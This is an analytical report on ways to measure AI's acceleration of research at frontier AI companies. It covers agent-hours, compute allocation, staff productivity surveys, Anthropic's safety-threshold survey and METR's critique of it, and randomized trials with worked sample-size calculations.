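The total for the same work varies sevenfold depending on how it is counted. eWeek reports that the 3.1 figure includes sub-agents, but OpenAI says this only about its count of simultaneous agents. OpenAI also does not explain how it counts waiting time. An agent that starts a training job and checks it for a minute every hour overnight could log ten hours if waiting counts, or ten minutes if it doesn't. Publishing working time and waiting time separately would resolve much of this ambiguity.

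The company then has to assign the hours to projects. It can ask researchers to label each session when they start it and give any sub-agents the same label. But some agents serve several projects at once. If an agent spends 700 hours in a month watching a computing cluster that ten projects share, the company could assign 70 hours to each, divide the hours in proportion to each project's use of the cluster, or count them as overhead and assign them to none. Work done for one project can also benefit a later one, as when a team cleans data for one model and reuses it for the next. Existing records may not help much. The data behind *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* could not show whether someone's parallel agents were working on one project or several, or whether a session had started sub-agents.

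To turn agent-hours into a ratio, the company also needs a count of human hours. If OpenAI assumed an eight-hour day but its researchers worked ten, the true ratio would be about 2.5 rather than 3.1.

### The same work with a faster model

Agent-hours fall when a faster model does the same work, as in the example of the ten-person team, but tokens and spending may not. Suppose a project requires agents to write 18 million tokens (the chunks of text that language models process, each about three-quarters of an English word). The company's first model writes 50 tokens a second, or 180,000 an hour, and costs $20 per million tokens. The company considers two replacements that would do the work equally well. One writes twice as fast at twice the price per token. The other has the same speed and price as the first model but makes fewer false starts and needs half as many tokens.

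| Model | Agent-hours | Tokens | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 18 million | $360 |
| Twice as fast, at twice the price | 50 | 18 million | $720 |
| Needs half as much text | 50 | 9 million | $180 |

AI does the whole project in each case. With the faster model, agent-hours halve, tokens stay the same and spending doubles. The example leaves out the time agents spend waiting for tests and other software to finish, which a faster model would not shorten.

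Token counts are less sensitive to speed and, unlike hours, can be used to check whether people could read everything the agents write. Wilmers and colleagues estimated this for Anthropic, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein reports that an employee in engineering and research would need 424 hours to read one week of their agents' output, and a week has only 168 hours. That output works out to about 8.5 million tokens. Employees in marketing and communications would need 12 hours.

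### Compute and capital

Chan and colleagues propose two measures that do not require timing an agent. The first is how a company divides its compute, or computing power, among training, evaluation, experiments, serving customers and internal inference, which means running models for its own staff. A shift towards internal inference would suggest that AI is doing more of the research. They recommend comparing internal inference with the compute used to serve customers, since company growth alone would probably increase both.

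They also name several confounders. A more efficient model may need less compute for the same work, so internal inference could shrink while automation grew. The split of inference between staff and customers also depends on the market and on investors' demands. If customers left, the internal share would rise even if researchers used no more inference. Companies may also classify the same activity differently.

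Companies probably track their compute closely, so the main work would be labelling each job by purpose. They may be less willing to publish the results, because competitors could learn a great deal from them. Chan and colleagues note that in 2024 many frontier companies stopped disclosing the compute used for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Anthropic, however, has since published its own figures for three measures, including compute allocation, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

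An episode at OpenAI shows why the whole distribution matters. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI found that over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had held about a quarter of the total allocation, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Anyone who saw only the Astra figure would have thought research had slowed sharply.

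The other measure is the capital share, or computing costs as a percentage of all research spending. Automation, bigger training runs, more expensive chips and waste can all raise it. Suppose a laboratory spends $20 million on staff, $20 million on running agents and $60 million on training and experiments, for a capital share of 80%. If it halves its staff costs and spends the $10 million saved on more agents, the share rises to 90%. The share would also rise to 90% if the laboratory instead kept staff and agent spending the same and increased spending on training and experiments to $160 million.

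Chan and colleagues suggest combining the two measures to tell such cases apart. In the example, agents account for 25% of compute spending at the start, 33% after the laboratory replaces staff, and 11% after it expands its training. The combination would still not reveal waste, because an agent that repeats the same mistake all night uses compute just as a productive one does.

### Inflating and deflating the figures

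If agent-hours include waiting time, the easiest way to raise them is to leave idle agents open. Retries also add hours. An agent that fails four times before it succeeds logs about five times as many hours as one that succeeds at once, so a worse model can produce a higher figure. A company can also give five agents the same task and keep only the best answer. This raises hours, tokens and spending, but it is hard to call padding because it sometimes gives better results. A company that does none of these things can still report the day's peak number of agents instead of the average.

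A company that wants to look less automated can leave some tools out of its count. Such gaps can also easily arise by accident. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used one month of Claude Code records from seven members of METR's technical staff, so it missed their work with other coding agents and with chatbots. OpenAI says its figures cover most but not all use of coding agents, because its researchers' tools change so quickly.

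A company could lower its reported ratio by moving work to another unit, because a ratio for the research organisation misses agents that a product team or an outside contractor runs, even if those agents are helping to build the next model. Running ten agents one after another instead of all at once leaves agent-hours unchanged but cuts the number of simultaneous agents from ten to one. If a company counts only the agents that employees direct, as Anthropic did for its six-to-one ratio, it can also lower the figure by letting more agents run without direction.

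## Asking staff how much faster AI makes them

A company can ask its staff how much more they achieve with AI, which lines of code and agent-hours don't show. Anthropic has published the results of several such surveys, which are estimates of uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies someone's output.

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports an August 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and thought it made them 50% more productive. Their estimates for a year earlier were 28% and 20%. One in seven said Claude more than doubled their productivity, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

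For almost every type of task, staff said they spent a little less time and produced considerably more. Some spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up its code or understand code they had not written. Asking only about hours saved would probably have shown a smaller benefit than asking about output.

Anthropic acknowledges the survey's weaknesses. About half of the respondents answered a post in the company's chat channels. The rest were recruited through direct messages to 207 people, 31% of whom replied. People with strong views about Claude were probably more likely to take part. The answers were not anonymous, so staff may have rated their employer's product too favourably. The comparison with 2024 also relied on respondents' memories.

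Anthropic's next figures come from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A system card is the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic surveyed 16 technical staff, whose estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% (twice the output) and a mean of 152%. The sample is so small that leaving out the highest estimate would lower the mean to about 115%.

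In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would without AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects respondents would have worked on even without AI.

Anthropic believes the true figure was "somewhat lower". It says that many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or subtleties in the question, and that developers can overestimate what AI does for them. Still, Anthropic found it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster. It does not claim that its research as a whole sped up as much. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company said in August that AI had made its research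 significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

The survey results rose from 1.5 times to 2 and then 4 times in about seven months, but they do not form a trend because Anthropic changed the respondents, the question and the model each time. For Opus 4.6, it deliberately included staff in infrastructure and maintenance roles, and noted that their estimates were lower than those in earlier surveys of its heaviest users.

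### Speed, output and value

People can give very different answers about the same week of work depending on what they are asked to compare. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but median estimates of how much it multiplied the value they produced ranged from 1.4 to 2, depending on the question's wording. METR defined value as what the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

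One reason for the gap is low-value extra work like that Kwa described at METR. Suppose an AI researcher works 40 hours a week. Without AI, each experiment takes her 10 hours, so she completes four. With AI, an experiment takes five hours, but her share of the computing cluster allows only six a week, which take 30 hours. She spends the remaining 10 hours building five interactive charts. Each chart takes two hours with AI but would have taken 30 by hand, so she never made them before. Her team finds a chart a tenth as useful as an experiment.

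| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster does AI make an experiment? | 10 ÷ 5 | 2 times |
| How much longer would this week's work have taken without AI? | (6 × 10 + 5 × 30) ÷ 40 | 5.25 times |
| How many hours does AI save on the work you used to do? | 4 × 10 − 4 × 5 | 20 hours |
| How many more things did you finish? | (6 + 5) ÷ 4 | 2.75 times |
| How many more experiments did you finish? | 6 ÷ 4 | 1.5 times |
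| How much more value did you produce? | (6 + 0.5) ÷ 4 | 1.63 times |

If a better model lets her make ten charts in the same ten hours, the answer to the second question rises from 5.25 to 9, while the value of her week rises only from 1.63 to 1.75 times. A company that asked that question would report a large acceleration.

METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys have been answering something like that second question. The March poll asked only about projects that people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most of the charts. But the researcher could still answer "2" because her experiments take half as long, or "1.5" because she completes 50% more of them.

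Extra work of this kind was common at Anthropic even in 2025. Staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude, such as data dashboards, documentation and exploratory work, would not have happened without it. They used Claude in 59% of their work, so the extra work was about 16% of everything they did. If the reported 50% gain counted this extra work at full value but it was worthless, the real gain would be about 26%. The true loss is surely smaller, because some of the extra work was useful. The calculation also assumes that people measured all these percentages in the same way.

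Questions about value avoid this problem but are harder to answer. METR asked people how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. A third question concerned a fraction of the value of their work. METR worded it so that the answers should roughly mirror those to the first question, but they did not. METR also expected higher numbers from the question about copies than from the one about months, because several people have to coordinate, but found no clear sign of this. Many respondents probably had no settled number in mind and worked one out from whatever the question suggested.

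METR found other reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group it examined, perhaps because they knew about its early 2025 trial. Developers in that trial overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. METR also reviewed the claims of seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results for only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

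The sample is also weak. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and METR recruited others from its own staff and their contacts. These weaknesses don't show that the median of 1.4 to 2 times is wrong, and METR considers averages that high plausible. But the figure doesn't reliably measure AI's effect on technical workers in general, let alone on researchers at a frontier developer.

### Could the model replace a junior researcher?

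Anthropic has also used a staff survey to help decide whether a model was dangerous. One of the thresholds in its safety policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. By the time of Opus 4.6, its models did so well on most of the automated tests for this that the results were no longer informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for such a researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that helps it act).

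Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the other five, some of whom had given answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The card's summary therefore said that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could become such a replacement.

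The same survey was the main evidence in the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR reviewed that section with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) concluded that the survey could not support the claim that the risk was very low.

METR's most serious objection to the survey's design was that the answer options were too coarse. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would have ticked the same box as if they had put it at 1%, even though a 40% chance of crossing a safety threshold within three months would be alarming.

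METR also doubted that staff could answer accurately. People had proved poor at estimating AI's effect on their own work, and this question was harder because they had to imagine what a model they had barely used could do with better tools.

The survey's framing may have lowered staff's answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, the stricter level of safeguards that a positive result would have triggered, and a statement at the top told staff that their answers would be a main input to the decision about ASL-4. The table containing the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR regarded the framing, the selective follow-up and the small sample as minor issues.

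A sample of 16 can miss a sizeable minority. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had said no, up to about 17% of its technical staff could have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level. A larger sample would measure the staff's opinion more precisely, but it wouldn't make that opinion more likely to be right.

METR may have underrated how much the selective follow-up matters. Suppose 20 people answer a survey, ten yes and ten no, and two on each side have misread the question and would switch after a conversation. Talking to everyone would leave the result at ten each, but talking only to those who said yes would change it to eight yes and twelve no, even if every correction was honest. Anthropic had good reason to query inconsistent answers, and METR found no sign of strong pressure, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But nobody checked whether any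 of the 11 people who answered "unlikely" had also misunderstood.

METR also found a counting error. One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question as intended, but Anthropic had counted them as a no. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". The correct result was that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.

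METR still agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind. It relied largely on outside evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a risky field of research.

### What Anthropic changed

METR dropped two objections from the second published version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report. It expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to add that the question had allowed only for "modest" improvements in scaffolding, but neither correction would fix the survey's design.

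For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people and did not follow up with any of them. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that follow-up discussions would lower these numbers, as earlier ones had, but it published them unadjusted. Publishing the unadjusted numbers is an improvement, though the sample was still tiny.

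Before any follow-up, five of 16 people leaned towards yes for Opus 4.6, and five of 18 gave Mythos Preview at least an even chance. The questions may not have been identical, but it is striking that the answers barely changed even though the typical estimate of uplift doubled between the two models. People may have raised their idea of what a junior researcher does as the models improved. Or the new model may have been much better at tasks that staff already delegated, while still lacking the judgement the job requires. Two surveys of this size can't show which explanation is right.

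Anthropic also gave the survey less weight. It said its main reason for thinking Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold was that, in extensive daily use, the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. Relying on daily use avoids the problems of a small poll, but the decision then depends on the judgement of the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, which is even harder for outsiders to check.

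The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 included a later and longer survey about Mythos Preview. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that most respondents did not expect the model to fully replace a junior researcher. But they gave it almost even odds of completing ambiguous week-long tasks, and thought it would probably manage well-defined ones. Asking about separate tasks is more useful than asking about replacing a whole person, because it shows which parts of the job the model can do.

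### What surveys can still do

Surveys can cover work that leaves no record, such as a conversation that saves someone from running a bad experiment. They can also help explain the numbers by revealing weaknesses that token counts would miss. Respondents to the Opus 4.6 survey said that the model lacked "taste" in finding simple solutions and struggled to revise its plans when it got new information.

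Staff surveys may also be better at comparing teams than at measuring any one of them. Chan and colleagues recommend them as one of the easiest ways for a company to track whether AI is speeding up safety research as much as capabilities research. If capabilities researchers report a threefold speedup and safety researchers a twofold one, and both overestimate by 50%, the true speedups are 2 and 1.33 times, but the ratio between them is still 1.5. The comparison fails if one team exaggerates more than the other, which is a real danger when one of them builds the coding agent that both are rating.

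Tracking a trend requires asking the same question each time. METR asked respondents one fixed question about value for three dates. They put their uplift at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Only the 2026 figure describes the time of the survey, and respondents may have adjusted their memories and forecasts to make a neat story. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show whether their forecasts matched what they later reported.

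It matters that the same people are surveyed each time, because a change in who responds can change the average. Suppose half of a company's researchers are heavy users with an uplift of 4, and half are light users with an uplift of 1.5. If heavy users make up 30% of respondents one year and 70% the next, the average rises from 2.25 to 3.25 even though nobody's work has changed.

### Steering the answers, and making that harder

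A company could produce that rise on purpose by advertising the second survey in a channel for keen users of its agents. It could also get a high figure by asking about speed without excluding the extra tasks, or by quoting the mean when a few people gave huge answers. It could get a low figure by asking about value, surveying people who rarely use AI, or comparing the new model with the last one instead of with no AI. Staff may also skew their answers towards what they think the company wants, without being asked, if they know that a high answer could delay a release or that the company will quote it to customers.

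METR recommends using larger samples and neutral wording, and letting respondents choose an option such as "<1% chance" or enter their own percentage. It also wants companies to say how much access respondents had to the model, and for how long. It would also help if companies published the whole questionnaire, as Anthropic did for its 2025 survey. METR could criticise the framing of the Opus 4.6 survey only because Anthropic had privately shared the questions with it.

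Anonymity should make it easier for staff to give an unwelcome answer, but surveying the same people repeatedly requires someone to know who they are. An outside organisation could run the survey, keep the names and give the company only totals for groups too large to identify anyone. Chan and colleagues suggest that third parties design such surveys. If the outside organisation also chose the sample and contacted every respondent whose answers were unclear, whichever way they leaned, the company would lose several of the easiest ways to influence the result. Staff would still have a stake in their employer's success, however the survey was designed.

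METR also suggests asking managers or productivity researchers how much more value employees produce with AI, because they might give more grounded answers than the employees. This is worth trying, though a manager who fought for a large AI budget has a reason to overstate the benefit.

Another option is to ask what people would give up to keep their AI tools. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep them for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it used an AI model to estimate salaries, and partly because employers get most of the benefit of an employee's extra output. The question was also hypothetical. METR proposes actually taking AI away from some respondents for a month in future surveys, so that people have a reason to answer honestly.

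## Randomized trials, and whether they could be required

In a randomized trial, an experimenter takes AI away for some of the work and measures what happens. In the simplest design, the experimenter lists tasks, flips a coin for each one to decide whether the person doing it may use AI, and compares how long the two groups of tasks take. The coin flip matters because people don't choose at random when to use AI. They may save it for tedious jobs, or turn to it only when stuck, and either habit would distort a simple comparison of work done with and without AI. Random assignment tends to give both groups a similar mix of easy and hard tasks, so a large difference in time probably comes from AI.

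Unlike survey respondents, participants in a randomized trial don't have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI. Survey answers can also agree with one another and be wrong. METR found anomalies serious enough to exclude the respondent in only 3% of the responses to its 2026 survey, yet it doubted the size of the reported gains.

### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour rather than a bonus for each finished task, because a bonus might have tempted them to split up their work or lower their standards.

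The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether AI was allowed. When it was, the developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The developers recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time spent on corrections a reviewer asked for.

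The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it, and the tasks with AI took 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%. Results like this are one reason *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term, since the word implies an improvement that the evidence may not support.

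The 19% comes from a regression that adjusts for how hard each task looked in advance:

log(time) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast) + error

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and the forecast is the developer's own prediction of the time needed without AI. The estimate of b was about 0.174, and e^0.174 is 1.19, a slowdown of 19%. By chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder, and dividing the average time with AI by the average time without it, unadjusted for the forecasts, would have given a slowdown of 34%.

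The result held up well when METR checked it. For tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% measured by the length of the recordings and 24% measured by the developers' own reports. METR found AI use in only 3 of 54 recordings of tasks that were supposed to be done without it.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking or cleaning up its output.

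There is too little data to conclude much about smaller groups. Only one developer reported more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor, and that person seemed to be about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that the others needed practice. A second developer then told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. Adding that person's tasks brought the apparent gain down to roughly zero.

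The trial tested the tools of early 2025, used by experts on mature software. Becker and colleagues point out that the result is compatible with large gains on small, new projects, and AI researchers write many small, new programs. The result cannot be used to estimate how much agents help a frontier developer's staff in late 2026. The participants' misjudgement of the tools' effect is more likely to have lasted than the slowdown, because better tools do not make it easier to know how long a job would have taken without them.

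According to Becker and colleagues, earlier trials found that AI helped developers do coding tasks faster, by 21% in a 2024 trial at Google and by 56% in a 2023 trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. But participants in the Copilot trial wrote a very basic web server, which is unlike most programming and probably resembles a lot of the text that AI models learn from. Other studies, including randomized trials, looked at people's real work and found that output rose by 14% to 51%, but they measured output by counting lines of code, commits or proposed changes, all of which can go up without any more work getting done. METR avoided this problem by fixing the list of tasks before randomizing.

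### A follow-up that many developers avoided

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more people. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for those ten, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more, and by an estimated 4% for the 47 newcomers, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

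METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the developers who expected to benefit most from AI did not take part. A growing share of developers said they did not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. One compared programming without it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had left out tasks they did not want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI shortens eight of them to eight hours each and the other two to one hour each, cutting the total by 34%, from 100 hours to 66. If the developer leaves out the two tasks where AI helps most, the trial will measure a cut of only 20%.

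Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, the finished tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was.

Agents also made the reported times ambiguous, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. If an agent runs for an hour and needs 20 minutes of attention, the developer could report 20 minutes, which overstates the benefit of AI, or 80, which understates it. METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound. That is reasonable given the developers and tasks missing from the trial, but errors in the reported times could have pushed the estimate either way.

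METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the reluctance worse, so some of the damage was avoidable. But higher pay would not have solved parallel work, and dependence on AI has grown since. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the method as "now unreliable".

METR set out several alternatives. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments at higher pay, so that people follow the rules. It could give everyone the same task, so that they can't choose tasks to suit themselves. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would remove the temptation to hold back particular tasks, but it would deter even more of the keenest AI users, and a trial of the same size would be less likely to detect an effect.

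### Trials on machine-learning research

METR has since tried the fixed-task design on AI research. For its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud asked participants to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular use.) Bravansky and Mahamud gave each participant eight hours of active working time and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, so nobody had to work without AI. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

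The design addresses the two worst problems of the earlier trial, since participants could not pick their tasks and had little reason to refuse. But the 1.8 figure compares one model with another, not with working unaided. The trial also counted only people's active time, so we cannot tell how long the agents ran or how many days the work took. Making a script run faster is also the sort of task where AI should do well, because every attempt produces a clear score. The trial did not test choosing which script is worth speeding up, or deciding whether to fine-tune at all.

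A trial with two groups also can't show whether the AI would have done as well without the person. That requires a third group in which AI works alone, as Chan and colleagues propose. Suppose people alone score 60, mixed teams 70 and AI alone 75. A trial without the third group would show that adding AI raises the score by ten points, but not that adding people to AI lowers it by five. Such results may be common. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) cites a finding that people working with AI do worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, although this depends on the task. It also cites research at Procter & Gamble in which individuals with AI matched teams without it, so it matters whether "people alone" means one person or several.

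Chan and colleagues want experimenters to set the rules of collaboration in advance, because those rules determine what the result means. If people mostly review the AI's work and the mixed teams win, human oversight is still improving the research. But a win for the mixed teams is no evidence about oversight if people and AI split the tasks and never interact.

The gap between the groups also depends on the participants' skill and on the tasks. Mixed teams have the advantage on long, ambiguous problems, while AI alone has the advantage on well-defined work that agents can do in parallel. Comparing results across years is also difficult because the human participants will change. However, where scores for human experts already exist, adding an AI-only group takes few extra resources.

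### How many tasks a trial needs

METR's 2025 results give a realistic idea of how much task times vary. With 136 and 110 tasks, a confidence interval of 2% to 39% implies a standard deviation of about 0.62 in the logarithm of the time, after adjusting for the forecasts. Roughly two-thirds of tasks therefore took between 0.54 and 1.86 times as long as the regression would predict. With that much variation, the number of tasks needed in each group is:

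n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ (log u)²

Here s is the standard deviation and u is the speed-up to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding an effect where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a speed-up of 1.5 times, log u is 0.405, so n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.384 ÷ 0.164 = 36.7. The trial needs 37 tasks in each group, or 74 in total. The same method gives these totals for other goals:

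| Goal | Tasks in total |
|---|---|
| Detect a speed-up of 2 times | 26 |
| Detect a speed-up of 1.5 times | 74 |
| Detect a speed-up of 1.2 times | 364 |
| Measure a speed-up to within about 10% either way | 652 |

Testing a large claim therefore takes few tasks. If a company's staff believe that AI makes them four times as fast, about a dozen tasks should be enough to tell whether AI speeds them up at all. Small effects take many more tasks to detect, which is why METR's interval came so close to zero even with 246 tasks.

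Detecting an effect is much easier than measuring its size. If a trial with 74 tasks found a speed-up of 1.5 times, the confidence interval would run from about 1.1 to 2. That would be good evidence that AI helps, but it wouldn't show whether the speed-up was above or below a legal limit of, say, 1.7.

Asking people to forecast how long each task will take is an easy way to reduce the number of tasks a trial needs. In METR's trial, the correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6. If the logarithms of those times were equally correlated, the 74-task trial would need about 115 tasks without the forecasts.

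These figures are for tasks of about two hours, and METR asked developers to break up anything longer. Research projects are harder to break up, and their length is harder to predict. If each project takes two weeks and the standard deviation is 1 instead of 0.62, a trial needs 192 projects to detect a 1.5-times speed-up. Few companies have that many similar projects available for a trial.

### Requiring trials inside AI companies

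The case for requiring trials is that most alternatives don't measure AI's effect on research. Lines of code and agent-hours only track activity, and surveys record what people believe. Trials could also replace surveys for comparing AI's effects on safety and capabilities research, though Chan and colleagues warn that trials take significantly more effort.

Money alone is a weak objection. At METR's original rate, 74 two-hour tasks would cost about $22,000 in pay. Even the trial with 192 projects would cost less than it seems, because the company wants most of that work done anyway. The main loss is the extra time spent on the half done without AI. If each of those 96 projects takes 80 hours instead of 53, the company loses about 2,560 hours, or roughly 1.3 years of one person's work. A frontier developer can absorb that loss. It would be less willing to delay a project that the next model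 depends on, and would probably try to keep such projects out of the trial, even though they matter most.

An employer can order its staff to take part in a trial, but they could still put off tasks until they are allowed to use AI, or use it secretly. Working "without AI" is also getting harder to define. METR let its first group of developers use search engines at all times, even though some search engines already relied on AI.

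Developers who rely on AI may also get worse at working without it, a possibility Becker and colleagues raise. If a task once took someone 10 hours by hand, and now takes them 12 hours by hand or 5 with AI, a trial would measure a speed-up of 2.4 times. Compared with the person's old skills, the speed-up is only 2 times. The trial would correctly measure how much the company now depends on AI, but it would overstate how much faster its research has become.

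Colleagues also affect one another's results. Suppose a task takes ten hours in a company with no AI and five hours with it. A researcher assigned to work without AI can still use a testing tool that a colleague's agent built, and finishes in eight hours. The measured speed-up is then 1.6 times instead of 2. It can also be too high. If colleagues' agents fill the queue for the computing cluster and the task takes 12 hours without AI, the measured speed-up is 2.4 times.

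Assigning whole teams would reduce this problem but require many teams. If a team's output, on a logarithmic scale, has a standard deviation of 0.3, detecting a 1.5-fold increase would take about nine teams with AI and nine without. Someone would also have to decide how to measure a team's research output, and nine teams would have to give up AI for months.

A company that chose the tasks for a trial could largely determine the result, even if it ran the trial honestly. Suppose half of its research hours, before AI, went to coding that AI makes four times as fast, and half to planning that AI makes 1.1 times as fast. The trial would find a speed-up of 4 if it included only coding tasks, 1.1 if it included only planning tasks, and about 1.7 if it sampled the hours fairly. An outside body could prevent the company from selecting favorable tasks by drawing them at random from the company's full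 list, though the company would still decide what goes on the list and how to divide the work into tasks.

Staff know whether they are using AI, so they can also change how hard they work. If a high result would bring tighter regulation, they could work more slowly on tasks with AI. If the company wanted to impress customers, they could do the same on tasks without it. Screen recordings would reveal idleness, but not deliberate slowness such as spending an extra hour checking code.

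Results also go out of date quickly. The developers in METR's first trial did most of their tasks in February and March 2025, before the release of Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and METR published the results in July. The second trial began that August, and METR reported on it in February 2026. Results from an annual trial would often apply to tools that a frontier developer's staff had stopped using.

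Even a perfect trial of individual tasks would not measure the effect on a whole organisation. When AI speeds up a few dozen tasks, the people doing them can start their next experiments sooner, but if everyone's tasks speed up, they may all end up waiting for the same chips.

### Designs that ask less of staff

A company could switch AI off on random days. Each researcher's days with AI could then be compared with their days without it, so differences between people would matter less. Most people would also tolerate a day without AI more easily than a month. But people would rearrange their work. A researcher who knows that Tuesday is a day without AI will spend it reading papers and leave the coding for Wednesday. Agents started on Monday evening may also still be running on Tuesday. Randomizing by week would reduce both problems but cause more resentment. Choosing the days at the last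 minute would also help, as long as the researcher had already committed to a list of tasks.

Randomizing access to new models is more promising. When a company has a new model ready for internal use, it could give the model to a random half of its researchers two weeks before the rest, or assign it to random tasks. Nobody would lose a tool they already had. The company could also hide the model's name so that staff would not know which version they were using, although experienced users might guess.

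This design also needs fewer tasks. Suppose the old model makes people 1.5 times as fast as they are without AI, and the new one makes them twice as fast. A company would need 584 tasks to detect the increase if it ran a separate trial of each model against no AI and then compared the results. It would need only 146 if it compared the two models directly.

However, each trial measures only the latest step. A company could multiply the steps together, so that gains of 1.3, 1.4 and 1.2 times give 2.18 times overall. But the errors would build up. If each estimate had a standard error of 0.1 on the logarithmic scale, the 95% interval for the total would run from about 1.6 to 3.1. Multiplying also assumes that people keep doing the same kinds of work, and some of METR's developers said that agents had changed which tasks they attempted.

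A third option is to vary the inference budget. The median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference a day by August 2026. The company could cap a random group of researchers at $300 a day for a few weeks and use its billing records to check whether they kept to the cap. People would presumably cut their least useful requests first, so the loss of output would show what the last $300 was worth rather than the first $300. That may be the more useful figure for a regulator that wants to know whether still more automation would speed up research. A company could also vary the computing power available for experiments, to find out whether chips or labour is holding its researchers back.

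An outside body could run any of these trials. It would hold the list of tasks, make the random assignments and publish its method of analysis before seeing any results. It would also need to count every task dropped after assignment, since a company could otherwise abandon those going badly.

METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows that a frontier developer will let outsiders see this kind of internal evidence, but that they may be able to publish little of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the redactions, but readers could not check much of the reasoning.

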